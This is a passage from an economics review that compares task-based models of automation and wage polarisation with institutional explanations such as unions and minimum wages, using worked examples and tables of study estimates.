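In the 2005 model, manual work is an ingredient of the single product, which is an odd way to describe a haircut or a home carer's visit. Autor and Dorn's 2013 model separates goods from services. High-skilled workers supply abstract labour to the goods sector. Low-skilled workers either do routine work in the goods sector or produce services by hand. Computers help to make goods and play no part in services. Apart from constants that set the units, goods output is

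Y_g = L_a^(1 − β) · X^β, where X = (L_r^μ + K^μ)^(1/μ)

L_a is abstract labour, L_r is routine labour, K is computer capital, and X is the total routine input from people and computers together. The exponent β is now the weight of *routine* input, the reverse of its role in the 2003 model. The exponent μ is between 0 and 1, and a higher μ means that computers replace routine workers more easily, because the elasticity of substitution between them is 1/(1 − μ).

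Consumers buy goods and services, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between the two. If σ is low, having more goods does little to make up for having fewer services. For example, a second television doesn't help someone who needs assistance getting out of bed. If σ is high, people readily replace services with goods, such as by buying a washing machine instead of sending out their laundry.

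As computers become ever cheaper, low-skilled workers move into services if

1/σ > (β − μ)/β

Each side of the condition is a rate of wage growth. Suppose computers already do most of the routine work, and goods output rises by 1 log point before anyone changes jobs. Services are now scarcer relative to goods, so service workers' pay, measured in goods, rises by 1/σ log points. Routine pay rises by (β − μ)/β log points, and abstract pay by 1. The condition holds when pay grows faster in service work than in routine work, the two jobs open to low-skilled workers. If μ is at least as large as β, routine pay does not grow and the condition holds for any σ.

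With β = 0.8 and μ = 0.4, the right-hand side is 0.5. The table shows the change in pay, in log points, when cheaper computers raise goods output by 10 log points, again before anyone changes jobs.

| σ | 1/σ | Abstract pay | Routine pay | Service pay | Long-run outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | +10 | +5 | +10 | Jobs and wages polarise |
| 1.5 | 0.67 | +10 | +5 | +6.7 | Jobs polarise, wages do not |
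| 3 | 0.33 | +10 | +5 | +3.3 | Neither polarises |

At σ = 1, service pay outgrows routine pay, so clerks and machine operators move into services. Service pay keeps up with abstract pay in the long run, though it may trail for a while because the new arrivals hold it down. At σ = 1.5, workers still move into services, but service pay falls steadily further behind abstract pay. At σ = 3, routine pay outgrows service pay, so people leave services for routine work. Pay then grows fastest at the top and slowest at the bottom, as it did in the United States from 1973 to 1988.

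The last column uses a strict test of wage polarisation: service pay must grow faster than routine pay and at least as fast as abstract pay. That requires σ to be no greater than 1. (One sentence in the published paper reverses this condition, but its equation 13 is correct.) A looser test would require only that service and abstract pay both grow faster than routine pay, and task prices at σ = 1.5 would pass it. Economists who disagree about whether a theory predicts wage polarisation may be using different tests.

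The model explains growth at the bottom much better than growth at the top. It fixes the number of high-skilled workers, so the share of people in abstract jobs cannot rise, but in the United States that share grew the most. Explaining the American case therefore also requires the growing supply of graduates, which the model leaves out.

### The 2011 model: assigning skills to tasks

The models so far tie each type of worker to one or two types of task. In the model in Acemoglu and Autor's 2011 review, the market determines which workers do which tasks. The model ranks a large number of tasks from simplest to most complex and divides workers into low-, medium- and high-skilled groups. Any group can do any task, but more skilled workers have a comparative advantage in more complex ones. In equilibrium, low-skilled workers do all the tasks below one cut-off, high-skilled workers do all those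 above a higher one, and medium-skilled workers do the tasks in between.

Each task receives an equal share of spending, so a group that does half of the tasks earns half of the total. The group's wage is that amount divided by the number of people in it. As an invented example, suppose that machines become able to do a fifth of all tasks, all in the middle, and that total output rises by 30 per cent.

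| | Share of workers | Share of tasks, before | Share of tasks, after | Wage before | Wage after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low skill | 30% | 20% | 17% | $13.33 | $14.73 |
| Medium skill | 50% | 50% | 35% | $20.00 | $18.20 |
| High skill | 20% | 30% | 28% | $30.00 | $36.40 |
| Machines | – | 0% | 20% | – | – |

Medium-skilled workers lose 20 per cent of all tasks to machines, but gain 5 per cent by undercutting other workers, taking 3 per cent of all tasks from low-skilled workers and 2 per cent from high-skilled workers. Higher output pushes up all three groups' wages, which more than offsets the lost tasks for low- and high-skilled workers but not for medium-skilled workers. If output rose enough, medium-skilled workers' wages would rise too, but would still fall relative to those of the other two groups.

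Automation may also widen the gap between the highest and lowest wages, depending on where the displaced workers go. In the example, they compete more with low-skilled workers, and the ratio of the highest wage to the lowest rises from 2.25 to 2.47. If they were better suited to complex tasks, they would compete more with high-skilled workers instead, and the ratio could fall.

In this model, wages depend on a worker's skill group, not their occupation. A medium-skilled worker earns $18.20 whether the job is in an office or a care home. Automating clerical work therefore lowers the pay of all medium-skilled workers, including those who have never been clerks. A study that measures only the fall in pay within clerical occupations might miss much of the effect.

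### Why machines would take the middle first

The 2011 model assumes that machines take over the middle tasks, and the usual justification is that simpler manual tasks depend on knowledge nobody can write down. In *Automation and Polarization*, Acemoglu and Loebbing (2026) offer a second reason, that automating higher-paid work is more profitable. Suppose a machine can do either a cleaner's job or a clerk's, and costs $12 for each hour of work it replaces. If cleaners earn $10 an hour and clerks earn $18, a firm will replace the clerks but not the cleaners.

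Their model has a continuous range of both skills and tasks. When machines take over a middle range of tasks, the workers whose tasks lie closest to it do worst, and relative wages improve with distance from it in both directions. Changes in relative wages therefore form a U-shape across the whole wage scale.

This pattern can end if machines become cheap enough, or pay at the bottom rises enough, for automation to spread to all of the simplest tasks. Automation then hits the lowest-paid hardest. A minimum wage makes this more likely. In the example, a minimum of $13 would make the cleaner worth replacing too. The two economists fitted the model to American wages in 1980 and to estimates of how automation had changed them by 2016–17. In their simulations, another fall of the same size in the cost of capital would raise inequality more than the last one did, because it would hit the lowest-paid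 harder. A minimum wage of $16 an hour would still narrow the wage gap considerably, raising pay at the bottom and lowering it at the top by reducing employment and output.

In this model, the wages of the lowest-paid workers therefore both affect automation and are affected by it. If a country with a high minimum wage has a different pattern of automation, that is not necessarily evidence against the task view.

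### What the wage prediction depends on

All of these models assume competitive pay, meaning that workers earn exactly what their work adds to output. Without this assumption, wages may not fall when routine work loses value, and they can fall even when it keeps its value, for example if workers lose a wage premium won by their union.

The wage effects also depend on how freely people change jobs. The 2003 model does not need workers to move between jobs, but in the later models the effect on manual pay depends heavily on how many displaced workers move into manual work. Pay at the top rises faster than other pay partly because few people can quickly qualify for those jobs. Autor puts the training time for many professions at five to ten years or more, and points out that young American men were slow to respond to the rising rewards for education. Among men with less than ten years' work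 experience, those with a college education supplied about 40 per cent of hours worked in 1975 and almost the same share in 2005.

Finally, consumers must be unwilling to replace services with goods. Autor judges that demand for manual services responds little to their price but rises with income, which supports pay in those jobs. But pay is held down because almost anyone can enter these jobs and computers do little to make a cleaner or a security guard more productive.

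For these reasons, Autor does not generally expect employment polarisation to produce wage polarisation, "except perhaps at certain times or in certain labor markets." The United States in the 1990s was one such case, when the labour market was extremely tight and pay in manual occupations rose. After 2000, service employment grew even faster, but pay in those jobs fell. Autor's "strong hunch" is that workers who could no longer find routine jobs were moving into manual ones.

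That explanation fits the models, but the opposite result would have fitted them too. If service pay had risen after 2000, an economist could have attributed it to consumers' demand for services. Pay at the bottom is therefore a weak test of the task view unless someone measures demand and the flow of displaced workers separately. The 2003 model makes a sharper prediction. All industries face the same computer prices, so those that started with the most routine work should buy the most computers and shift their workers furthest towards non-routine tasks.

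## The task view's evidence from industries and local labour markets

Autor and colleagues tested this prediction on 140 American industries. For each industry, they calculated how much of its task input was routine in 1960, and ranked it by the percentage of its workers who used a computer on the job in 1997. Hardly anyone used one in 1960, so the 1997 ranking shows which industries adopted computers most in the years between. The line that best fits the data is

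computer-use percentile in 1997 = −24.56 + 1.85 × routine task share in 1960

An industry with the average routine share, 40 per cent, has a predicted rank of 49, compared with 68 for an industry with a share of 50 per cent. That gap corresponds to a difference of about 13 percentage points in the share of workers with a computer. The coefficient is nearly four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. However, the 1960 routine share accounts for only a tenth of the variation in the ranking, so most of the differences in computer use between industries had other causes.

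### Computers and the decline of routine work

Between 1970 and 1998, routine cognitive input in the American economy fell by 8.7 centiles and routine manual input by 4.3, with each occupation's task scores held fixed. Most of the decline came from changes in the mix of occupations within industries, and less from the growth of industries that had never needed much routine work.

If computers caused the decline in routine work, it should have been steepest in the industries that adopted computers fastest. Autor and colleagues estimated the relationship between the two separately for each decade. In the average industry, the share of workers using a computer rose by about 19 percentage points a decade between 1984 and 1997. Multiplying that rise by each decade's coefficient gives the change in routine cognitive work associated with computer use.

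| Period | Change associated with computer use (centiles per decade) | Actual change within industries (centiles per decade) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–70 | −0.8 | +1.1 |
| 1970–80 | −2.1 | −0.5 |
| 1980–90 | −2.7 | −2.1 |
| 1990–98 | −3.4 | −3.6 |

The 1960s are a check on the method. Few firms had computers then, so an industry's later adoption of them should not predict changes in its routine work during that decade. The estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, but it is too imprecise to rule out a relationship as strong as in the 1970s. The evidence is better for the 1990s, when computer use accounts for nearly all of the fall in routine work. The results also depend on the choice of variables. With the economists' four-variable composite for routine cognitive work, the link with computer use was statistically significant only in the 1990s.

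This test uses computer adoption after 1984 to explain changes that began in 1960. To address this weakness, Autor and colleagues repeated it with national accounts data on investment since 1959. Industries that invested more in computers per worker cut routine work more, while overall capital investment explained little. This supports the task view because it suggests that the cuts were tied to computers rather than to general modernisation, which might also lead an industry to employ fewer clerks.

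Routine work fell even among people with the same education, so the decline is not fully explained by computerising industries hiring more college graduates, who do less routine work wherever they are employed. Among high-school graduates, routine work fell much faster in the industries that computerised fastest. Among college graduates, there was no clear relationship with computerisation, probably because they did so little routine work to begin with.

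Work also changed within occupations. In 1976, the Labor Department's careers handbook described secretaries as typing, taking shorthand and dealing with callers. By 2000, it described them as training new staff and doing research on the internet. Across 470 occupations, those where computer use grew fastest had the largest falls in routine cognitive work between the 1977 and 1991 editions of the DOT. Routine manual work showed no such pattern.

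This evidence does not prove whether firms reorganised their offices because they had bought computers, or bought computers because they had decided to reorganise. Autor and colleagues thought firms made the two decisions together.

### The 60 per cent figure

The best-known estimate in the 2003 paper, given in its abstract, is that the task model can explain 60 per cent of the shift in demand towards college labour from 1970 to 1998. To calculate this, the economists first estimated how the share of graduates in an industry or occupation varies with the tasks it involves. They then used these estimates to convert changes in tasks into changes in the demand for graduates. Finally, they compared the result with the total growth in relative demand for graduates, which they inferred from employment and the college premium using the two-group model.

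The body of the paper contains several versions of this calculation, with quite different results. The table uses the standard elasticity of substitution of 1.4.

| Period and method | Demand growth from task changes (log points a year) | Total demand growth (log points a year) | Share explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–98, predicted from computer investment, moves between occupations only | 0.76 | 3.86 | 20% |
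| 1980–98, predicted from computer use, including changes within occupations | 2.29 | 3.81 | 60% |
| 1980–98, from observed task changes, including changes within occupations | 1.51 | 3.81 | 40% |

The 60 per cent therefore matches the calculation for 1980 to 1998, although the abstract gives it for the longer period. It is also larger than the share that observed task changes can explain, because it counts the predicted effect of computers on tasks and leaves out anything that pushed the other way. The choice of elasticity matters as well. The task calculation assumes that employers can't substitute other workers for graduates at all, and applying the same assumption to total demand raises the top of the range to about 90 per cent. Autor and colleagues called the exercise illustrative, and the share is probably better described as "a substantial part" than as a single number.

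Whichever figure is right, it measures demand for education. The only pay measure in the calculation is the gap between graduates and everyone else, so a bookkeeper and a cleaner who both left school at 18 count as the same kind of worker. The calculation can't show whether the bookkeeper's pay fell relative to the cleaner's, which is what wage polarisation is about. It also leaves out changes in task prices. The 2003 paper provides good evidence that computers changed what people do at work, but it does not directly test wages for routine work.

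### Comparing 722 commuting zones

Autor and Dorn's 2013 paper does test wages. Computers cost much the same everywhere in the United States, so Autor and Dorn compared places that differed in how much routine work computers could take over. They divided the mainland into 722 commuting zones and calculated the routine employment share of each.

They also extended their model from one economy to many regions. Goods can be traded between regions, but local services such as haircuts and restaurant meals can't. Graduates can move to wherever they earn most, while less-educated workers stay where they are. When computers become cheaper, employers in the regions with the most routine work buy the most computers. Graduates there become more productive, more graduates arrive, and demand for local services grows. Clerks and machine operators who lose their jobs move into those services. A region that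 started with a large share of routine jobs should therefore end up with more computers, service jobs and graduates. Service pay should also be higher there if consumers are unwilling to replace services with goods.

A simple comparison of zones could mislead. A temporary boom in banking, for instance, might raise the number of clerks in a city and the number of waiters at the same time. Autor and Dorn dealt with this by using an instrument, a variable that predicts a zone's routine share but should have no other connection with its later growth. Theirs came from the industries that each zone had in 1950:

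predicted routine share = sum over industries of (industry's share of the zone's jobs in 1950 × routine share of that industry's jobs in other states in 1950)

If 60 per cent of insurance jobs and 10 per cent of farm jobs were routine, a zone with 30 per cent of its workers in insurance and the rest in farming would have a predicted share of 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.25. With 60 per cent in insurance, the predicted share would be 0.40. Using figures from other states prevents a zone's own staffing habits from affecting its prediction, and using figures from 1950 means the measure predates commercial computing. But a zone's old industries may have affected its later growth in other ways, such as by exposing it to imports, and the instrument can't remove these effects because it is based on the same industries.

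The evidence supported the first predictions. Zones with larger routine shares adopted more personal computers per employee in the 1980s and 1990s, even after adjusting for the industry and size of their workplaces. Less-educated workers in these zones moved into service occupations faster. More graduates also arrived in these zones, as the regional model predicts.

### Rising pay in service and clerical work

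Autor and Dorn compared the wages of workers without a college education in 1980 and 2005, separately for each broad occupation group. Each coefficient in the table gives the extra growth in log wages associated with a one-unit higher routine share at the start, where one unit is 100 percentage points. The coefficient for service occupations is 0.381, so a zone with an initial routine share of 38 per cent would have predicted wage growth 2.7 log points higher than a zone with 31 per cent (0.381 × 0.07 = 0.027).

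| Occupation group | Coefficient | Extra wage growth in the more routine zone, 1980–2005 (log points) |
|---|---|---|
| Service | 0.381 | +2.7 |
| Clerical | 0.337 | +2.4 |
| Machine operators | −0.388 | −2.7 |

Service jobs and service pay both grew faster in the more routine zones, as the theory predicts. An influx of displaced clerks could not have produced both results by itself, so something must have raised demand for services. The effect is modest, however. Service wages rose by about 16 log points nationally over the period, and a fairly large difference in routine share was associated with an extra 2.7 log points, or about a tenth of a log point a year. Comparisons between places also can't show how much of the national rise was due to computers, because they leave out anything that raised service pay equally everywhere.

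Machine operators' pay also fits the task view. It grew more slowly where there had been more routine work to automate, and by the end of the period, their pay in the more routine zone had fallen by 5.4 log points relative to service pay.

Clerical wages do not fit the task view's prediction. Clerical work is the standard example of a routine occupation, and clerical jobs did decline in the more routine zones, but clerical wages there rose by almost as much as service wages. If computers had reduced demand for clerks and nothing else had changed, both jobs and pay should have fallen. The wage prediction does hold for machine operators, but in 2005 they were far outnumbered by clerical and retail sales workers, the group for which it fails, who were more than four times as numerous.

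Autor and Dorn acknowledged that the clerical result weakens their wage findings. The result fits the task view if the clerks who kept their jobs were the better-paid ones, or if their work became more valuable, as it seems to have done for the secretaries who now train staff. Both explanations are plausible, but each weakens other wage evidence for the theory. If average pay in an occupation can rise while the price of its routine tasks falls, then a fall in average pay, as for machine operators, is not clear evidence that the task price fell. The service result is open to the same doubt, because the mix of people who clean and serve food also changed.

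The clerical result may also be part of a wider pattern. In *Skill-Replacing Technology and Bottom-Half Inequality*, Danieli (2026) argues that standard versions of the theory can't explain, among other facts, why routine workers' average wage hasn't fallen substantially. In Danieli's alternative model, technology replaces the skill that routine tasks used to require, rather than the workers.

### Offshoring, richer customers and immigration

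Clear rules make a task easier to program and easier to explain to a contractor in another country. A company can replace its payroll clerks with software or send the work to Manila. Either way, a zone that had many payroll clerks loses clerical jobs, so a high routine share might predict the effects of offshoring as well as automation.

Researchers can partly separate the effects of automation and offshoring because some routine work must be done on site. A supermarket can replace a cashier with a machine but can't move the job abroad. Some non-routine work, such as software design, can be sent overseas. Autor and Dorn measured how easily each occupation could move by using O*NET ratings of whether the work requires face-to-face contact or being on site. They added the local average of this measure to their regressions, and the routine share still predicted the growth of service jobs. Offshoring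 is therefore unlikely to fully explain this relationship, although the measure doesn't show which jobs actually moved abroad.

Trade in goods seems to have affected employment differently. *Technical change and automation of routine tasks* (Charnoz and Orand, 2017) summarises American research showing that import competition reduced employment at all skill levels. This is hard to reconcile with the growth in low-skilled service jobs, so imports are a poor explanation of employment polarisation, even if they badly damaged particular towns.

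A second rival explanation is that high earners became richer and busier for reasons unrelated to automation, and so bought more services. Autor and Dorn tested this by controlling for the growth of pay near the top of each zone's wage distribution and the hours that graduates worked. But in their own model, cheaper computers raise graduates' pay and graduates then buy more services, so holding top pay constant may remove part of the effect they were trying to measure. The routine share still predicted service growth with these controls, which if anything strengthens their case.

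The analysis also took account of immigration, since many immigrants work in cleaning, food service and care. A larger supply of workers can explain the growth in service jobs, but it should hold down service pay, which rose. Immigration might still explain why service employment grew more in some cities than others.

Autor and Dorn concluded that none of these rival explanations was the main one, but their tests concerned the growth of service jobs. They did not run the same set of checks on the wage results, which were already the weaker part of the paper.

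### Job polarisation in Europe

If computers caused these changes, other rich countries should show similar ones. *Explaining Job Polarization* (Goos and colleagues, 2014) found that employment polarised across 16 Western European countries between 1993 and 2010. An estimated model in which automation and offshoring both reduce the cost of some tasks explained much of the change in each occupation's share of employment.

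Their model separates two effects of cheaper routine work. Suppose an insurer needs 50 clerks to handle its policies, and new software lets it handle the same number with 30. Clerical work then shrinks relative to other work within the industry. But the insurer's costs have also fallen, so it cuts its prices and sells 20 per cent more policies. It now needs 36 clerks, so the industry's growth has saved six of the 20 jobs. The model accounts for much of the polarisation within industries and much of the polarisation that arises because some industries grow faster than others. In an earlier version of the study, also titled *Explaining Job Polarization*, Goos, Manning and Salomons (2011) reported that such shifts in product demand had softened the impact of both technology and offshoring. They found that routineness was the most important factor behind the changes in employment and that offshoring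 played some role.

The pattern is less clear in France. Charnoz and Orand note that low-skilled jobs there have grown rather little, and that the country's economists dispute whether "polarisation" is the right word.

The European evidence makes it less likely that something peculiar to the United States caused the changes in American jobs. It leaves the question about wages open, because the countries set pay in very different ways. The same fall in demand for clerks could reduce their pay in one country and only their numbers in another. Employment can polarise without wages doing so, as happened in Canada.

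The 2011 study also found that changes in wage-setting institutions explained little of Europe's job polarisation. Supporters of the task view can fairly cite this against the idea that weaker unions or lower minimum wages reduced the share of mid-wage jobs. But it is little help in judging whether those institutions affected pay. If a union loses its power and every machinist at a plant takes a 10 per cent pay cut, wages in the middle fall, but the number of machinists may not change.

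### Lower pay across the jobs that remain

The most direct challenge to Autor and Dorn's wage results is Bosquet, Maarek and Moiteaux's *Routine-biased technological change and wages by education level* (2021), which used much the same method. They also compared 722 commuting zones, but from 1970 to 2010, and examined how workers with different amounts of education fared. They defined routine work as all sales, clerical, production, craft and operative jobs, and based their instrument on each zone's industries in 1960. They measured wages as the annual earnings of people who worked full time all year, adjusted for age, sex and race.

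Bosquet and colleagues found that a routine share 5.7 percentage points higher at the start of a decade lowered wages over the decade by 3.3 per cent for people with no more than a high-school education, and by 2.5 per cent for those with some college but less than four years. They found no robust effect on people with four-year degrees. Without the instrument, the estimated effects are only about a third or a quarter as large. They suggest that low wages may have protected some routine jobs, which would hide part of the effect in a simple comparison, or that the routine share contains measurement error.

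They then split each zone's wage change into two parts. The *between* part comes from people moving into occupations that pay more or less, and the *within* part comes from changes in pay inside occupations. In a hypothetical town, half the workers are clerks earning $20 an hour and half are cleaners earning $18. Ten years later, 30 per cent are clerks earning $19 and 70 per cent are cleaners earning $17, so average pay has fallen by $1.40, from $19 to $17.60. A dollar of that fall is within occupations, because both jobs pay a dollar less. The other 40 cents is between occupations, because a fifth of the workforce moved from clerking to cleaning, which pays $2 less.

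In the actual data, with occupations grouped into four broad categories, the between part made up only 3 per cent of the wage effect for the least educated group and 11 per cent for those with some college. More detailed categories raise these figures because people also move between jobs within a broad category. But even in individual data with 77 occupations and 43 industries, moves between occupations and industries accounted for only 25 and 30 per cent.

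Workers who move from routine to manual jobs, such as clerks who become cleaners, do lose pay, but too little to explain most of the fall in wages. Routine jobs did not pay less educated workers much more than manual ones. Comparing people with the same broad level of education, Bosquet and colleagues put the advantage at about 11 log points for the least educated and 8 for those with some college. If a tenth of the least educated workers moved from routine to manual jobs and lost 11 log points each, the group's average wage would fall by only 1.1 log points.

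Pay also fell in the jobs that were expected to gain. The table shows their estimates for the least educated group, converted to the same 7-point gap, next to Autor and Dorn's.

| Occupation group | Autor and Dorn (log points, 1980–2005) | Bosquet and colleagues (log points per decade, 1970–2010) |
|---|---|---|
| Service | +2.7 | −3.6 |
| Clerical | +2.4 | −2.4 |
| Machine operators | −2.7 | −4.2 |

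These numbers are not strictly comparable, because the two studies define routine jobs differently and cover different periods. Still, the disagreement about service pay is too large to be explained by rounding or units. Part of it may arise because Bosquet and colleagues held the growth in each zone's share of graduates constant, and less-educated workers' wages rose faster where that share grew. In Autor and Dorn's account, automation raises demand for services partly by bringing in graduates, so holding that growth constant would remove some of the gain in service pay.

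Falling pay across all these occupations is compatible with the task view as a whole. The 2011 model allows for it, since displaced clerks compete for other people's jobs, and Bosquet and colleagues interpret their results this way. The larger losses among workers under 30 fit too, since people looking for a first job are the most exposed to extra competition. But the estimates weaken the claim about polarisation, because automation reduced service pay by more than clerical pay, which would widen the gap between the bottom and the middle instead of closing it.

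However, Bosquet and colleagues inferred this competition from lower wage growth in places whose industries in 1960 had depended on routine work. They did not follow displaced workers into new jobs and measure whether pay there fell. They acknowledge that the national decline in routine jobs used in their measure could reflect offshoring as well as automation. Controlling for changes in local manufacturing and service employment reduced the estimates by about 15 per cent. Anything else that cut pay throughout communities built on the same old industries could produce the same pattern.

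## The institutional view: pay depends on bargaining power and rules

A loss of union power could also lower pay throughout a community, even for people whose work no machine can do. Economists who hold the institutional view think something like this happened across the United States. The Economic Policy Institute's *The zombie robot argument lurches on* accepts that automation has displaced workers in particular occupations, but it blames wage stagnation and inequality on policy decisions about trade, collective bargaining, labour standards and unemployment. It points out that automation also advanced in decades when everyone's pay grew. In this account, clerks and machinists fell behind mainly because they lost bargaining power.

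### A bargaining formula

The task models assume competitive pay. In the institutional view, the value of what a worker adds to output is only the most an employer would pay. The least a worker would accept is the outside option, which is what the worker could get by leaving, whether from another job or from unemployment benefit. The difference between the two is the surplus, and

wage = outside option + share × surplus

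The share, a number between 0 and 1, represents the worker's bargaining power. Suppose a machinist adds $30 an hour to a firm's output, could earn $18 elsewhere, and gets half of the $12 surplus. The wage is 18 + 0.5 × 12 = $24. The table shows how the wage could fall.

| | Value of output | Outside option | Share | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | $30 | $18 | 0.5 | $24 |
| The union loses power | $30 | $18 | 0.25 | $21 |
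| Other jobs get worse | $30 | $14 | 0.5 | $22 |
| Both of these happen | $30 | $14 | 0.25 | $18 |
| Machines make the same parts more cheaply | $26 | $18 | 0.5 | $22 |

When the union loses power or other jobs get worse, the machinist does the same tasks for less money. The bottom row shows the task view's explanation, in which the work itself loses value. An economist who saw only the wage fall from $24 to $22 could not tell whether the work had lost value or the machinist's other jobs had got worse. Profits would help to distinguish the two, because the employer's profit per hour starts at $6 and rises to $8 if other jobs get worse, but falls to $4 if the work loses value.

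Competitive pay is a special case of the formula. If rival firms would pay the machinist $30, there is no surplus to divide, so the wage is $30 whatever the machinist's share. Bargaining power therefore matters most to people without good alternatives.

### Why pay can differ from the value of output

An employer with few rivals for labour can pay workers less than their output is worth, even without negotiating. Economists call this power monopsony. Suppose a care home employs ten carers at $15 an hour, and each brings in $22. To attract an eleventh, it would have to offer $16 and raise the other ten to match. The eleventh carer would cost $26 an hour ($16 plus ten raises of $1) but bring in only $22, so the home doesn't hire one. If the minimum wage were $16, the home would have to give the ten raises anyway, so an eleventh carer would cost only $16 and be worth hiring. Under monopsony,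 a moderate minimum wage can therefore raise both pay and employment.

Workers can also earn more than they could elsewhere. A firm with few competitors for its customers may earn unusually high profits, and its workers may get part of them as rent. Anna Stansbury and Lawrence Summers (*Brookings Papers on Economic Activity*, 2020) give several reasons why firms share rents. A union may force them to, or managers may fear that workers will form one. Some managers run a firm partly for its staff, and some find that generous pay increases effort and goodwill.

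The other influences mainly affect the worker's outside option. When unemployment is high, a worker who quits may wait months for another job, so even a well-paid machinist has less reason to refuse a pay cut. A minimum wage sets a floor under the lowest pay, and may also raise pay for people who earn slightly more, because the jobs they could move to now pay better.

### Unions and inequality since 1936

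Economists used to have little data on American unions at their peak, because the Current Population Survey did not ask about membership until 1973. Farber, Herbst and colleagues (2021), in *Unions and Inequality over the Twentieth Century*, filled the gap with about 980,000 survey responses, mostly from Gallup polls, going back to 1936. They found that union households consistently had incomes 10 to 20 log points higher than similar non-union households. This advantage shrank by about 4 log points with each extra year of schooling. Incomes also varied less among union households than among comparable non-union ones.

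These advantages reduced inequality most from the 1940s to the 1960s, when union members were much less educated than other workers. Farber and colleagues used three methods to estimate how much unions contributed to changes in the Gini coefficient, a measure of income inequality that runs from 0 (all incomes equal) to 1.

| Method | Share of the fall in inequality, 1936–68 | Share of the rise, 1968–2014 |
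|---|---|---|
| Comparing union households with similar non-union ones | 23% | 10% |
| Comparing years, for the whole country | 35% | 21% |
| Comparing states over time | 14–17% | 12–15% |

The household comparison measures only the effect of unions on their members' own incomes. The national comparison can also capture effects on non-union pay and on politics, but it may include the effects of anything else that rose and fell alongside unions, and the economists regard its estimate as an upper bound. The comparison between states removes the influence of any technology that affected all states in the same way, and it still shows a role for unions.

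None of these methods rules out that something else made unions grow and inequality fall. For stronger evidence, the economists studied two federal policies. The Wagner Act of 1935 protected the right to organise, and during the Second World War the government promoted unions at firms with defence contracts. In the states that these policies affected most, union membership rose more and inequality fell more. The estimates imply that a rise of 10 percentage points in membership cut the share of income going to the top tenth by 6.2 points. The Korean War provides a check, because defence money went to much the same states without the pro-union conditions, and neither membership nor inequality responded.

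This is good evidence that unions can reduce inequality, but weaker evidence of how much their decline increased it. The wartime policies brought unions into the country's largest companies, such as General Motors and Ford, and recent union losses may not have had effects as large. The study also measures household income, which includes a spouse's earnings, so it does not directly show what happened to hourly wages.

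### Which wages unions raise

A non-union firm may raise pay to discourage its workers from organising. Because of this "threat effect", comparing union and non-union workers can understate how much unions affect pay. Fortin, Lemieux and Lloyd (2021), in *Labor Market Institutions and the Distribution of Wages*, estimated the effect for 1979 to 2017. They set 57 cut-offs along the wage scale and estimated how a worker's chance of earning more than each one varied with the minimum wage, the unionisation rate in the worker's state and industry, and characteristics such as education. This let them predict how wages would have been distributed if unionisation rates and minimum wages had not changed.

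In most estimates, each extra percentage point of unionisation in a state and industry raised non-union wages there by 0.11 to 0.15 per cent. A fall of 10 points would therefore cut non-union pay by little more than 1 per cent on average. The effect was largest in the lower middle of the wage scale, small at the bottom and negative above roughly the 80th percentile. Few of the lowest-paid workers belong to unions, and their pay depends mostly on the minimum wage. At the top, union pay scales tend to hold salaries down.

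The table shows the changes that Fortin and colleagues set out to explain. The upper gap is the 90th percentile of wages minus the median, and the lower gap is the median minus the 10th percentile.

| | 1979 | 1988 | 2000 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men: upper gap (log points) | 58.8 | 69.3 | 79.3 | 90.1 |
| Men: lower gap (log points) | 69.3 | 75.9 | 72.8 | 70.7 |
| Men: unionisation rate (%) | 33.7 | 22.9 | 16.8 | 12.7 |
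| Women: upper gap (log points) | 56.8 | 66.7 | 74.6 | 86.5 |
| Women: lower gap (log points) | 38.2 | 61.9 | 61.1 | 58.8 |
| Women: unionisation rate (%) | 17.6 | 15.3 | 13.4 | 11.5 |

Men's upper gap grew by 31 log points. The decline of unions explains about 20 per cent of this growth counting only its effect on members' pay, and about 40 per cent, or about 12 log points, including the threat effect. Unions and minimum wages together account for 53 per cent of the rise in overall wage inequality among men and 28 per cent among women, measured by the standard deviation of log wages.

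The threat effect is the less certain part of the union estimate, because nothing like the wartime policies exists for this period. The three economists tried to use recent laws that weakened unions in Indiana, Michigan and Wisconsin, but the results were too imprecise, so they relied on differences in unionisation between states and industries. If automation eliminated unionised factory jobs in Ohio and also held down pay in the state's non-union factories, their estimate of the threat effect could include some of automation's effect. The economists controlled for state and industry trends, and argued that the threat effect is probably real because it follows the same pattern across the wage scale as the direct effect on members. But automation could produce a similar pattern, since routine occupations are most common near the 30th percentile of the occupational ranking.

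### Minimum wages and the lower half

Between 1979 and 1988, inflation reduced the real value of the federal minimum wage by about 30 log points. The gap between low and median wages widened over the same years, especially among women. In 1999 the economist David Lee compared states by how close the minimum wage was to the state's median wage. He concluded that the falling minimum explained all of the widening, and that the gap would otherwise have narrowed.

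Autor, Manning and Smith (2016), in *The Contribution of the Minimum Wage to U.S. Wage Inequality*, identified a flaw in this comparison. Suppose a state's true median wage is $8, but one year's survey puts it at $7.60. The 10th percentile and the minimum wage then both look 5 log points closer to the median than they are. The error therefore makes it look as if a higher minimum, relative to the median, compresses low wages. The economists avoided this by using only the variation that came from changes in the legal minimum, which survey errors cannot affect.

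Their estimates are much smaller than Lee's. The lower gap among women grew by nearly 25 log points from 1979 to 1989. It would still have grown by 11 to 15 points if the minimum had been at its low 1989 value throughout, so the falling minimum explains about half of the rise. It explains 30 to 40 per cent of the rise for men and women together, and very little of it for men alone. This is plausible, because no more than 6 per cent of men's working hours were paid at or below the minimum in any year.

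Fortin and colleagues reached a very different result for the same decade. They estimate that minimum wages and unions together account for all of the growth in men's lower gap between 1979 and 1988 and 74 per cent of the growth in women's. The results differ partly because few states set their own minimum wages in the early 1980s, so Autor, Manning and Smith had to estimate the effect largely from changes after 1990, which were smaller and often temporary. A large and lasting fall in the minimum might have a larger effect, for example by keeping low-paying firms open when they would otherwise have closed and lost their workers to better-paying ones.

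The two groups also disagree about whether minimum wages affect people who earn more than the minimum. If the minimum is $5 and some workers who earn exactly that report $5.30 in a survey, a rise in the minimum will appear to raise the pay of people who earn more than it. Autor, Manning and Smith could not rule out that such errors explained the entire apparent effect. When Fortin and colleagues partly corrected for them, the effect shrank but generally remained positive.

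On either estimate, the minimum wage mattered a good deal for women in the 1980s. Autor, Manning and Smith attribute the rest of the growth in the lower gap to the underlying wage structure, but that structure reflects unions and employer power as well as technology. Their result limits how much the minimum wage can explain, but it doesn't show that routine tasks explain the rest.

### The decline in workers' rents

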